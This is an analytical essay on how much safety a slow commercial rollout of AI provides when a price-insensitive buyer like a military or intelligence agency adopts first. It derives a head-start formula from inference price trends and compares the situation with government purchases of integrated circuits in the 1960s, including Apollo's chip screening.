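# When one buyer ignores cost: how much safety a slow commercial rollout of AI provides

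## The argument that slow rollout gives time, and the buyer it leaves out

After a company trains an AI model and puts it on sale, businesses, hospitals and government offices spend months or years working out what to do with it. This spread is the system's *rollout*, measured by who uses the system and how much. Some researchers expect the rollout of advanced AI to be slow, either because the systems will cost a lot to run or because organisations change slowly, and they think this provides some protection. While few people use a system, its failures do limited harm, and there is time to find and correct them before everyone depends on it. The *safety margin* is the time between first small-scale use and wide use.

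How much a slow rollout protects people depends on who the first users are. Most customers won't pay more for a system than its work is worth to them. A military or an intelligence agency might, if its leaders thought the system would give them an advantage over a rival. Such a customer is a *price-insensitive buyer*, one whose decision to use a system hardly changes with the price. It could have a *head start*, a period when it uses the system for serious work while ordinary buyers still find it too expensive. During that period, the public could easily believe that nobody relied on the system yet.

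### Invention, spread and the cost of running a model

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four things that people tend to lump together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption rises. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives an example from programming. The language model is the invention, a code editor with AI inside it is the innovation, and the early adopters are individuals who build simple apps with it.

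The gap between the first stage and the last can be large. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The figures are old, but they show why the number of users is a poor measure of how much a society relies on a technology.

A language model also costs money each time it is used, because it has to compute every answer afresh, whereas an extra copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing. The computing power used to produce answers is called *inference compute*, as distinct from the computing power used in training. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared training to sending someone through school and university, and inference to the time that person then spends on a job. An employee with a hundred minutes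 will write a better report than one with ten, and a model also does better when it can draft, criticise and revise its text, but somebody has to pay for the extra time on every report.

Ord gives a rough formula for the total in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

$$C \approx ND + C_{\text{post-training}} + dNI$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in the model (the numbers set during training), $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text, $d$ is the number of questions users ask, and $I$ is the number of tokens the model generates per answer. The middle term covers refining the model after its main training. For a model in the class of OpenAI's GPT-4, Ord uses $N = 10^{12}$, $D = 10^{13}$ and $I = 10^{3}$. The developer incurs the first term only once, while the last term grows with every question and overtakes the first after about ten billion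 questions.

### The cost version

Until about 2024, developers improved their models mostly by making the main training run bigger. Then the leading companies reportedly found that bigger runs were bringing disappointing gains, and they turned to inference compute instead. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), Ord revised his argument about what happens if most further improvement comes from inference compute.

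Greater use of inference compute reduces how many copies of a model can run at once. The chips that train a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it; Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has estimated millions. If each copy needs a hundred times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Each tenfold increase in inference can also raise the cost of using the system by up to tenfold, so the first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do. Ord compares two prices for a human-level system in the 80,000 Hours interview. At 10 cents an hour, companies would try to use it for all kinds of jobs, while at $10,000 an hour it might at first change very little. As the price fell, more groups would find the system worth having, so it would enter society gradually and its release date would matter much less.

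Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. The first systems with a given capability need a lot of inference compute, so they are expensive to use and few copies can run at once.
2. Buyers compare the price with what the work is worth to them, and most of them wait.
3. The price comes down gradually.
4. Wide use therefore begins well after first use.
5. In the meantime, researchers and policymakers can examine the system while hardly anyone depends on it.
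6. So there is time to find and fix failures.

Only premise 2 depends on buyers weighing cost. A price-insensitive buyer doesn't wait, and the limit on copies may not constrain it much either, because it may care about only a few tasks. Suppose it wants ten thousand times the ordinary effort on each question, which is $10^{7}$ tokens per answer. By Ord's numbers, a million such answers would take about as much computing as the model's main training run, and five thousand would take half of one percent of that. There is a precedent for this multiple, since OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times the compute of its smallest reasoning model, though Ord warns that many techniques stop improving well before they can use so much. A shortage of copies therefore holds back an economy-wide rollout far more than it holds back one agency with a short list of hard problems.

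Ord recognizes this gap. He told the interviewer that unequal access worried him most outside the open market, where a developer might use enormous amounts of inference for its own purposes, or its home government might want the same abilities. Premise 5 also depends on somebody paying the early price, as in Ord's example of a six-hour demonstration of superhuman AI before the UN General Assembly at a million dollars an hour. A price-insensitive buyer with an interest in safety would therefore strengthen the argument. The problem is a buyer that pays the same price to use the system and tells no one what went wrong.

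Premise 1 may also fail, for reasons unrelated to buyers. Developers can use the extra inference during training: they let a model reason at length, then train a new model to produce the improved answers directly. Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero far surpassed human level by repeating that cycle. Ord accepts that the cycle could work for language models and that it could stall early. If it works, the resulting model could be cheap to run from its first day, and the cost version of the argument would give no safety margin. However, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) found moderate evidence that the cost per hour of work was rising along with capability, though other analysts dispute this reading of the data.

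### The adoption version

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow rollout even if running a model costs next to nothing, because they think people and institutions set the pace. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station, until they redesigned their buildings and ways of working around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The pair compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. To show why caution makes sense, they cite Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Regulations such as the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices and the European Union's AI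 Act add further delay.

The essay contains a second, more specific claim that bears directly on safety. Before an organisation lets a system near consequential decisions, Narayanan and Kapoor write, the system will have had to perform reliably in less critical settings. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail there, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The argument then runs:

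1. AI does harm mainly through use, so the speed of invention matters less than the speed of adoption.
2. Organisations in risky fields answer for failures, through liability, regulation or lost business.
3. They therefore try a system on less critical work first, and extend its role only after it has done well.
4. Failures at each step come to light, and developers correct them before the next.
5. So there is time to find and fix failures.

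Premise 2 depends on the organisation bearing the consequences of failure. The price of the system plays no part in the argument. A buyer with unlimited funds could still be as cautious as a hospital if a mistake would end its commander's career, and a buyer on a tight budget could be reckless if others suffered for its mistakes.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the forecast of slow adoption. Much of the evidence concerns older predictive tools, and the essay itself calls for more empirical work on the lag. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the thesis that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and a colleague repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities does. But in the Knight First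 Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor note that an attacker can do harm without going through organisational adoption. The adoption version of the argument therefore offers a safety margin against accidents, but misuse needs separate defences.

### Why military AI may differ

In the 2025 essay's passage on arms races, Narayanan and Kapoor also write that they "explicitly exclude military AI from our analysis" because it involves "classified capabilities and unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". They later call military AI an area of concern, but they leave open whether armed forces will adopt AI fast and whether the usual brakes on adoption fail there. They mention only the military, although their point about classified capabilities applies just as well to a civilian intelligence agency.

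In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, cites the exclusion and argues that the forces that slow AI in civilian life are weak in the military, or even speed it up. He gives three reasons.

- **Competitive incentives.** A hospital loses little by waiting until a tool has proved itself. An army that waits may face an opponent that didn't. Commanders prepare for the worst case, so doubt about what AI can do, which makes a company hesitate, gives a military a reason to hurry. Procurement rules offer fast tracks for urgent or classified needs, and the Pentagon's current AI strategy tells the department that "speed wins".
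- **Costs that others bear.** A firm pays for a failed project out of its own limited funds, and its customers can sue. Taxpayers pay for a failed weapons programme, and civilians on the battlefield suffer the gravest consequences of error.
- **Secrecy.** When a chatbot invents a legal citation, a judge notices. In war there is often no reliable account of what happened. Classification keeps the data from independent evaluators, and the state secrets privilege, which lets the US government withhold sensitive evidence from a court, can block a lawsuit.

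The first two grounds count against premises 2 and 3 of the adoption version because they give militaries a reason to skip the slow progression from minor tasks to major ones. Secrecy counts against premise 4 because it can stop outsiders from learning of failures, even if it does not make adoption faster.

Sullivan argues from prominent cases and does not measure how fast militaries adopt AI compared with other organisations, so his article is better evidence that militaries have a motive to hurry than that they actually do. His second ground is also partly a matter of degree, since companies too have pushed the costs of poor safety onto others. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, mines and meatpacking among the industries where this happened until regulation made the companies pay. Such regulation is harder to apply to an army, because the law limits the government's liability and courts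 tend to defer to the executive on national security.

### Three kinds of slowness

"Slow rollout" can mean a high price, slow adoption, or deliberate delay by the developer, and money affects each differently.

Price is the only source of delay that a rich buyer is certain to overcome, provided a developer is willing to sell and there are enough chips to run the system. Money can only partly speed up adoption. An agency can hire engineers and buy equipment, but its staff still have to learn what the system gets wrong, and security officials still have to approve the software for government networks. If Sullivan is right, a military gets through these obstacles faster than a hospital would, but it might also be slower, and we can't tell which from its indifference to price.

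Deliberate delay is different because the developer refuses to sell a model, or sells it only to selected partners, while it tests the model or gives defenders time to prepare. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluation before release could provide this time if done well. They expect a few months at most, since freely downloadable models follow close behind the best ones. A high bid doesn't end this kind of delay, but a government may still get early access if the developer chooses it as a partner or the law lets it demand access. The delay then holds back everyone except the government, so a measure meant to widen the safety margin also lengthens the government's head start.

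To judge a particular case, such as a new model that a defence ministry wants to use, a reader has to answer these questions, in this order:

1. How long would the head start last, given the price today and the speed at which it is falling?
2. When a government bought a new technology first in the past, did its spending shorten the wait for everyone else?
3. Does this buyer in fact get the system before others, or do security approval and its own procedures make it late?
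4. Where would failures first occur, and would anyone outside hear of them?
5. Which public AI laws cover this use, and which exempt national security?
6. What oversight exists inside the military or the agency?
7. What conditions can the developer write into its contract, and can it enforce them?
8. Which measures could restore the time that the buyer's early use takes away?

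## How to calculate the head start that money buys

The length of a head start depends on how fast the price of a capability is falling and how much more one buyer will pay than everyone else. The price that matters is the *price of a fixed capability*, which is the cost of getting a task done to a given standard, whichever model does it. A company's price list is a poor guide to this, because its newest model may cost more than its last one even as the work the old model could do gets cheaper every month.

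### Deriving the formula

Suppose a task costs $P_0$ when a model can first do it, and the price then falls by a factor $g$ each year. After $t$ years the price is

$$P(t) = \frac{P_0}{g^{t}}$$

Ordinary buyers will pay up to $V$, which is what the task is worth to them. One other buyer will pay up to $W$ times as much. Each starts when the price has come down to its own limit, so setting $P(t)$ equal first to $WV$ and then to $V$ gives the two starting dates:

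$$t_{\text{rich}} = \frac{\ln(P_0/WV)}{\ln g} \qquad t_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{\ln(P_0/V)}{\ln g}$$

The head start $H$ is the second date minus the first. The launch price and the ordinary value of the task both cancel, leaving

$$H = \frac{\ln W}{\ln g}$$

$H$ is the number of years the price takes to fall by a factor of $W$. For a buyer willing to pay 100 times the ordinary limit, $H$ is 2 years if prices fall tenfold a year, because two tenfold drops make a hundredfold drop. It is about 4.2 years at $g = 3$ and 1.25 years at $g = 40$.

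The cancellation works only if the capability is at first too expensive even for the rich buyer. Otherwise that buyer starts on launch day and can't start sooner by paying more. The head start is then $\ln(P_0/V)/\ln g$, with $P_0/V$ in place of $W$. This formula always applies to a buyer that will pay any price. If the launch price is already below $V$, everyone can afford the capability at once and money buys no head start.

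Suppose a task costs $10,000 at launch and is worth $10 to a company and $1,000 to an intelligence agency. If the price falls tenfold a year, the agency starts after one year and companies start after three. If it falls only threefold a year, the agency starts after 2.1 years and companies after 6.3. The slower fall more than doubles the time the agency has the capability to itself, from 2 years to 4.2.

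The slower the commercial rollout, the longer the rich buyer is the only user. A slow fall in price gives everyone else longer to prepare, as Ord argues, but in this example the agency is already using the system for two thirds of the companies' wait, however fast the price falls. In this simple model, wide use begins as soon as ordinary buyers accept the price, so the safety margin and the head start are the same period. That period protects the public only if someone outside the agency learns what went wrong during it.

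### How fast prices are falling

The most careful measurement is *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), from a group at MIT. The group collected the lowest available price for each model from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplied it by the number of tokens the model needed to complete a benchmark, or standard test, and estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. Among models that no earlier rival had beaten on both price and score, that cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The decline was similar for software engineering, though based on only 21 data points. When the group included models that weren't the best value at the time, the decline was slower.

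Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the same range, "very roughly", in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Its example comes from FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total bill was about a third as large. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall in a year.

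Other published figures are much higher. An older Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, and by a factor of 40 a year for GPT-4's level of performance on PhD-level science questions. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* reported a 128-fold fall during 2025 for the level of OpenAI's o1 model. Both sources track the price per token, so they miss any change in how many tokens a model uses to finish a task. Epoch AI now considers its older figures poor evidence, both for this reason and because developers may have tuned models to the tests.

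Counting tokens can also make the head start look too long. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Those rates would give head starts of about 7 and 10 years in the formula if willingness to pay differed a hundredfold. But the paper tracks the price per token in each tier of the market, and economy models can do far more today than they could two years ago, so the price of matching the older models' capabilities has fallen much faster.

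One of the largest reported falls in cost comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the cost of scoring around 90% fell roughly 390-fold in one year. The figure rightly measures dollars per puzzle, but it covers only one kind of task and starts from an unusually expensive point.

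| Source | What it measured | Yearly fall, $g$ | Head start at $W = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole test at the same score | 5 to 10 | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
| Epoch AI | Cost of about 27% on FrontierMath | about 5 | 2.8 years |
| Epoch AI | Price per token, GPT-4-level science answers | 40 | 1.25 years |
| Artificial Analysis | Price per token, o1-level models | 128 | 0.95 years |
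| OpenAI | Cost per grid puzzle at a similar score | 390 | 0.8 years |

A factor of five to ten is the sensible starting point, with 3 and 40 as the slow and fast cases. The right factor could be higher or lower. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, against 1.7-fold for the lowest band. A rich buyer has a reason to pay extra only near the top, and at the 31-fold rate, paying a hundred times more would buy a head start of only 1.3 years. On the other hand, Epoch AI warns that cheap models trained to imitate bigger ones tend to score better on benchmarks than their general ability warrants, and that models below a certain size may be unable to do difficult work. If so, the price of real work is falling more slowly than the price of test scores, and the head start is longer than the table shows.

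The price does not fall smoothly, either. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for $3.26 a task instead of $7.63. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list kept by the foundation that runs the ARC puzzles, dates the two models one day apart. A head start expected to last another six months can therefore end as soon as a competitor releases a cheaper model.

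### A worked case

The grid puzzles are useful because there is a human price to compare with. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* records that people had solved the tasks for roughly $5 each. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's o3 in late 2024 at $4,500 a task, about 900 times as much. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher at $11.64 a task.

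With a 900-fold gap and a 390-fold yearly fall, the formula gives a buyer who ignores price a head start of 1.14 years, or about fourteen months. A buyer with a limit of $500 a puzzle would have waited four months, then had a nine-month lead over buyers with a limit of $5. The price did drop below $5 on about this schedule. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring 93.0% for $1.88 a task. This is weak confirmation, because the rate of decline was calculated from the first twelve of those fourteen months.

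The starting price is uncertain, but this matters little to the result. Gundlach and colleagues put o3's cost at about $3,000 a task, which lowers both the gap and the yearly fall and so leaves the head start at fourteen months. A more serious objection is that the cost fell largely because less parallel computing was used on each puzzle, according to Vahdati and colleagues. Much of the original price therefore paid for a wasteful way of using the model, and an early buyer with good engineers might have found a cheaper one. A task that needs all that computing would probably get cheaper more slowly.

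Office work is the opposite case. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.2 produced reports, spreadsheets and similar work at less than 1% of what expert professionals cost. It also reported that experts judged the results at least as good as a professional's 71% of the time. A firm would still have to pay someone to check the work. But if the cost estimate is even roughly right, the launch price was below what ordinary buyers would pay, so money bought no head start.

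New capabilities can still be expensive when they first appear. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of matching older ones fell. An agency that keeps paying for the newest system could therefore have one head start after another, without a gap. A lead of about a year is substantial at the current pace. OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, rose from 54.2% in December 2025 to 95.8% in November 2026.

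### What the highest effort costs, and what it buys

A buyer can also pay for more ability from a model already on the market by choosing a version that uses more computing on each answer. The prices of these versions differ by less than a hundredfold. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $168 per million output tokens at launch, 12 times the standard version's $14. Artificial Analysis measured the cost of GPT-6 Astra at $0.82 per task on the low effort setting and $3.26 on the max setting, a factor of four.

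If the most an ordinary buyer will pay is the price of the cheaper version, a twelvefold price difference gives a head start of 1.1 years when prices fall tenfold a year and 1.5 years when they fall fivefold. A fourfold difference gives seven to ten months. These estimates are better than the hundredfold case for an agency buying products that companies can also buy, because there may be no such product on which it could spend a hundred times more.

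These figures are still generous, because the formula assumes that the more expensive version can do something the cheaper one can't. In OpenAI's own tests, the version costing twelve times as much scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 52.9% for the cheaper one. The gain was larger on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, where the score rose from 65.8% to 77.9%. An intelligence agency might well pay for that. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the usual pattern, in which scores level off as a model thinks for longer.

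Higher reasoning effort sometimes costs less. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model played unfamiliar games, first with only the notes it chose to carry forward, then with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. With notes alone, the highest effort scored 62.7% for about $26,000, while low effort scored 17.5% for about $38,000. With the better software, every effort setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9% and cost $17,000 to $23,000 in total. Better software improved the score more than raising the effort did, and ordinary companies can use such software too.

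### How much work a large budget pays for

Even a buyer that ignores the price of each task has a budget. At $1,000 a task, $200 million pays for 200,000 tasks, or about 550 a day for a year. That could be a lot of work on a few important problems, but it would not make AI part of a large organisation's daily routine. At $10 a task, the same budget pays for 20 million tasks.

Suppose the agency spends $200 million a year while the price per task falls tenfold annually, from $1,000 to $10. It would complete about 780,000 tasks in the first year of its head start and 7.8 million in the second. The agency could therefore go from experimenting with the system to depending on it while companies were still waiting for a lower price.

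Low volume limits the harm a faulty system can do, but it also makes rare faults hard to find. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, it will produce about two bad failures in 200,000 tasks, which the people involved could easily put down to chance. In 20 million tasks, it would produce about 200. A first year with few failures is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe, even if the agency reports every failure it sees.

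### Where the estimate can go wrong

The formula assumes that anyone willing to pay the price can get the computing, but there may not be enough chips at any price. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in computing capacity for agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model does in many steps, at 4.6 times in a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in use takes three years, unless the computing needed per task falls. Developers also want the same chips for themselves. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month.

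A chip shortage could make the head start longer or shorter than the formula gives. If the agency outbids companies for chips, commercial prices stay high and the head start lasts longer. It is shorter if developers and cloud companies have already reserved the chips, because the agency then has to wait too. In both cases, the signs of a shortage would be waiting lists, usage caps, and prices that stop falling even though models are becoming more efficient.

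Extra spending may also fail to buy the capability. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in early September. Better software around the model accounts for part of the jump, but GPT-6 scored 62.7% without it. An agency with unlimited money in July would probably have had to wait for the new model like everyone else. To check whether extra spending helps, an agency can run the cheap and expensive settings on a sample of its own tasks, without telling the graders which setting produced which result. If the results are about the same, the extra spending isn't giving it a head start.

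The formula underestimates the head start when the best model is not yet for sale, because price then doesn't decide who starts first. Suppose a developer lets an agency use a model six months before anyone else, then releases it at a price companies are willing to pay. The formula would give a head start of zero, but the true figure would be six months. If the release price is too high for companies, the six months are added to however long they then have to wait. A sign of this error would be agency staff using a model that is on no public price list.

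The number most open to dispute is $W$, because no one publishes the most an agency would pay for a task. But even a large error in $W$ changes the answer fairly little. If prices fall tenfold a year, a guess that is ten times too high adds one year to the answer. If they fall fivefold a year, it adds 1.4 years. An agency that negotiates rates, keeps most staff on the cheaper settings or delays projects until the next price cut has a lower $W$ than its reputation suggests. A starting figure is what the agency spends today on having people do the same work, compared with what a company spends on similar work.

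Companies also differ in how much they will pay. A drug maker or a trading firm might pay 20 times the ordinary limit for the right task. An agency willing to pay 100 times the limit would then be paying only five times as much as these firms, which gives it a head start of about eight months if prices fall tenfold each year. If such firms talk openly about what goes wrong, the public could start learning of failures well before most businesses can afford the system.

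Finally, the formula assumes that the price falls at the same rate whoever is buying. A large early customer might speed up the fall by giving suppliers the money and practice they need to make the product more cheaply, as the US government may have done for integrated circuits in the 1960s. Suppose an agency will pay a hundred times as much as commercial customers. If its orders raised the yearly fall in price from fivefold to tenfold, its head start would shrink from 2.9 years to 2. In that case, the supplier's costs should drop faster as government orders grow, and commercial customers should start buying earlier than the old trend implied.

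## Integrated circuits in the 1960s, when the government bought first

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors and other components in one piece of silicon. Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor built the first ones between 1958 and 1960. For the next few years, almost all the customers were contractors working for the US government, which paid high prices and demanded very reliable parts. By 1967, other customers were buying more chips than the government. The case shows how long one rich buyer stayed ahead and whether the failures it found helped later buyers.

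### Why missiles and spacecraft justified the price

Military electronics often broke down in the 1950s. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND paper on the government's role in the microelectronics industry, cites a 1952 study that found that 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of faulty vacuum tubes. Transistors were more reliable, but engineers used them to build more complicated equipment, in which the connections between parts also failed. Integrated circuits removed many of those connections.

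Integrated circuits also saved weight. The Air Force wanted its Minuteman II missile to fly further than the first Minuteman without carrying less or becoming less reliable. According to the Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a report from about 1965, the choice was between developing a new propulsion system and shrinking the guidance electronics. The Air Force did care about price, but a new rocket motor would have cost so much more than a computer full of expensive chips that the price of a chip hardly affected the decision.

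The Apollo guidance computer had to fit into two cubic feet of spacecraft, and NASA wanted a 99.8% chance that it would work throughout a mission. Eldon Hall led its design at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Hall (1972) explains that spare circuits could not provide this reliability because every arrangement the engineers studied used too much space, weight or power, so they needed parts that almost never failed.

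Few private companies had such problems. The first chips cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced, according to *1962*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's industry timeline. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker, decided against using the chips in its System/360 computers.

### Who bought, and at what price

Slomovic gives the value of US chip shipments and the part that went to the federal government, including the Defense Department, NASA and the Central Intelligence Agency. The last column here is the difference between the two.

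| Year | All shipments ($ million) | To the government ($ million) | Government share | To everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

The government figures for the first three years are estimates. The government's share fell even though it spent more every year, because other customers increased their orders much faster.

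Apollo's part in this is less certain. Laws (2019), in *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*, writes that the project used 60% of US chip production in 1963. But he also writes that it bought nearly 200,000 chips for the first version of the computer, at an average of $20 to $30 each. That comes to between $4 million and $6 million over several years, while the industry shipped $16 million worth in 1963 alone. The 60% may refer to the number of chips rather than their value, or it may be too high.

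Published chip prices are incomplete and show different rates of decline. *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (Electronics World, 1965) gives an average chip price of $20 in 1963 and forecasts $1 by 1970. *How the Government Helped Spur the Microchip Industry* (FedTech, 2018) gives $32 for a single chip in 1961 and $1.25 in 1971. Prices for individual products fell faster. Laws reports that MIT paid Fairchild $43.50 each for 100 simple logic chips in early 1962, and Electronics World listed a similar Fairchild chip at 99 cents in November 1965.

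With these prices, the head start formula gives:

| Prices compared | Yearly fall | Head start at 10 times the ordinary limit | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 (1961) to $1.25 (1971) | 1.4-fold | 7.1 years | 14.2 years |
| $20 (1963) to $1 (1970, forecast) | 1.5-fold | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| $43.50 (early 1962) to $0.99 (late 1965) | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |

The last row is the most useful because it comes closest to following one capability, while the averages cover a changing mix of products. The comparison still isn't exact, because the first price was for a small order of a new product and the cheaper chip may not have worked over the full military temperature range. Even at the last row's faster rate, chip prices fell more slowly than the five- to tenfold a year measured for AI, so the same difference in willingness to pay gave a longer head start than it would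 with AI.

The history fits the last row fairly well. The government was buying chips in 1962, and the first commercial computer with chips, the SDS 92, shipped in 1964, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. With prices falling 2.7-fold a year, a two-year lead implies that the government would pay about seven times as much as the first commercial customers. Other buyers did not overtake the government until 1967, and IBM shipped no computer with chips until 1969. Price can't explain all of that delay, since many companies also doubted that chips would be reliable.

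Spending money did not always get the government its chips sooner, either. Laws writes that the Navy agreed in 1959 to pay Texas Instruments $1,000 each for 64 early circuits, but they arrived in 1962, too late for the missile computer that needed them. When MIT later ordered chips from five more companies, only one delivered on time.

The government's spending probably shortened the wait for other buyers. From 1962 to 1965 it bought about 79% of all chips by value. Slomovic argues that its large orders let manufacturers learn how to make chips cheaply, while the high prices it paid gave companies a reason to enter the business. At Fairchild, which was struggling to keep up with Apollo's orders, a new way of growing the silicon layers raised the share of usable chips more than 25-fold. That method had been developed for transistors, so Apollo's orders can explain Fairchild's hurry to use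 it but not its invention. Nobody can observe how fast prices would have fallen without the government, and after 1966 most of the orders that funded further learning came from other buyers.

### What Apollo's engineers did about failures

The Apollo computer used a single type of chip for all its logic, a gate made of three transistors and four resistors. Using more types would have reduced the number of chips, but with only one, the engineers could buy it in very large numbers and study all the ways it failed.

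*The Application of Failure Analysis in Procuring and Screening of Integrated Circuits* (Hanley, Partridge and Hall, 1965) describes how technicians tested each lot of up to 5,000 chips. They moved every chip between −65 °C and 150 °C, checked its package for leaks, baked it for a week, spun it at 20,000 times the force of gravity and then ran it for another week. They also shook and struck a sample of the chips, then opened them for inspection. The lot stayed in storage until engineers had worked out what caused the failures.

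The cause of a failure could matter more than the number of failures. If a defect always shows up under test, testing every chip removes it. Corrosion inside the package develops slowly, so two weeks of testing may reveal it in only one or two chips, even though bad washing or drying at the factory has probably affected the whole lot. The engineers therefore set stricter limits for defects that their tests were likely to miss, and could reject thousands of chips that had passed every test. They based the limits on a study of more than 200,000 chips.

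This work exposed large differences between suppliers that used much the same technology. In the first trials, 5% of one company's chips failed, compared with 26% and 58% for two others. The gap was even wider in use. *A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits* (Hall, 1965) reports a failure rate of no more than 0.0015% per thousand hours for the best supplier's chips and up to 1.8% for the worst supplier's. The first version of the computer contained about 4,100 chips. At those rates, a computer built with the best supplier's chips would have a chip failure about once in 16,000 hours, and one built with the worst supplier's could have one every 14 hours.

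Good suppliers could also get worse. NASA's contractors bought none of these chips between June and October 1964, so the leading manufacturer stopped its production line. After it restarted, several lots had more defects, of more kinds, until customers' reports helped the company correct them. Hall lists other problems in the programme, including leaking packages, a gold-aluminium compound called "purple plague" that broke electrical connections in transistors, and loose metal particles that caused short circuits.

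Even this buyer sometimes let bad parts through. Hall recalls that production managers, under schedule pressure, once used components the reliability group had told them to reject, and the modules containing them failed and had to be scrapped. The programme then required a NASA waiver for any failed lot that went into a flight computer, and the waiver stayed with the computer's records. Even so, the engineers waived some of the poor lots from late 1964 because they weren't yet sure of their own limits, and chips from several of those lots later failed, as Hanley and colleagues report.

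Even so, Laws counts fourteen crewed missions, nine of them to the Moon, without a failure of the guidance computer.

### How far the knowledge travelled

The case for a demanding first buyer is that the buyer suffers when the product fails, so it pays to find out why. It tells the manufacturer, which corrects the fault and then sells the improved product to everyone else, so later customers benefit without experiencing the failures themselves.

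Much of that chain was in place for chips. MIT sent its findings back to the manufacturers. Most chips for the first version of the computer came from Fairchild, which also sold to other customers, so a correction could improve its ordinary output too. The government often required a second company to make the same part, which spread know-how between competitors. The engineers presented their methods at a conference in 1965 and printed the test procedures and rejection limits in full, although they replaced the suppliers' names with letters. The civilian product was also close to the military one. According to the trade magazine Electronics (1964), Fairchild said its cheap industrial chips matched the military versions except in temperature range.

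The clearest benefit may have come slightly earlier, from transistors. According to FedTech, Fairchild won an order in 1958 to supply them for the first Minuteman missile, but they often failed in laboratory tests. The company solved the problem with the planar process, which protects the silicon under a layer of oxide and later made it possible to mass-produce chips for every kind of customer. The inventor of the process had already been working on the idea for more than a year, so the military order added urgency and a market for a solution that was already being developed.

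There is less evidence that civilian customers received chips of Apollo quality. Hanley and colleagues observed that competition and low prices discouraged manufacturers from screening out failures unless a customer insisted on it. Rejecting bad lots cost a manufacturer only about as much as the standard sample tests, but an ordinary customer with small orders could hardly demand it. Slomovic finds that in most cases civilian products benefited indirectly, as companies applied lessons from military production to new designs. Every customer could benefit from corrections to the factory process, but only the buyer that had asked for extra testing received it.

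### Where the comparison with AI fails

Apollo's engineers chose a part simple enough to test completely. They knew what output each combination of inputs should produce, and a faulty chip only gave the wrong signal or none. An AI agent can take a series of steps that nobody specified, and whether it fails may depend on an instruction or situation that no tester thought of. Testing for such failures has no close equivalent to the two weeks of heat and vibration that the chips went through.

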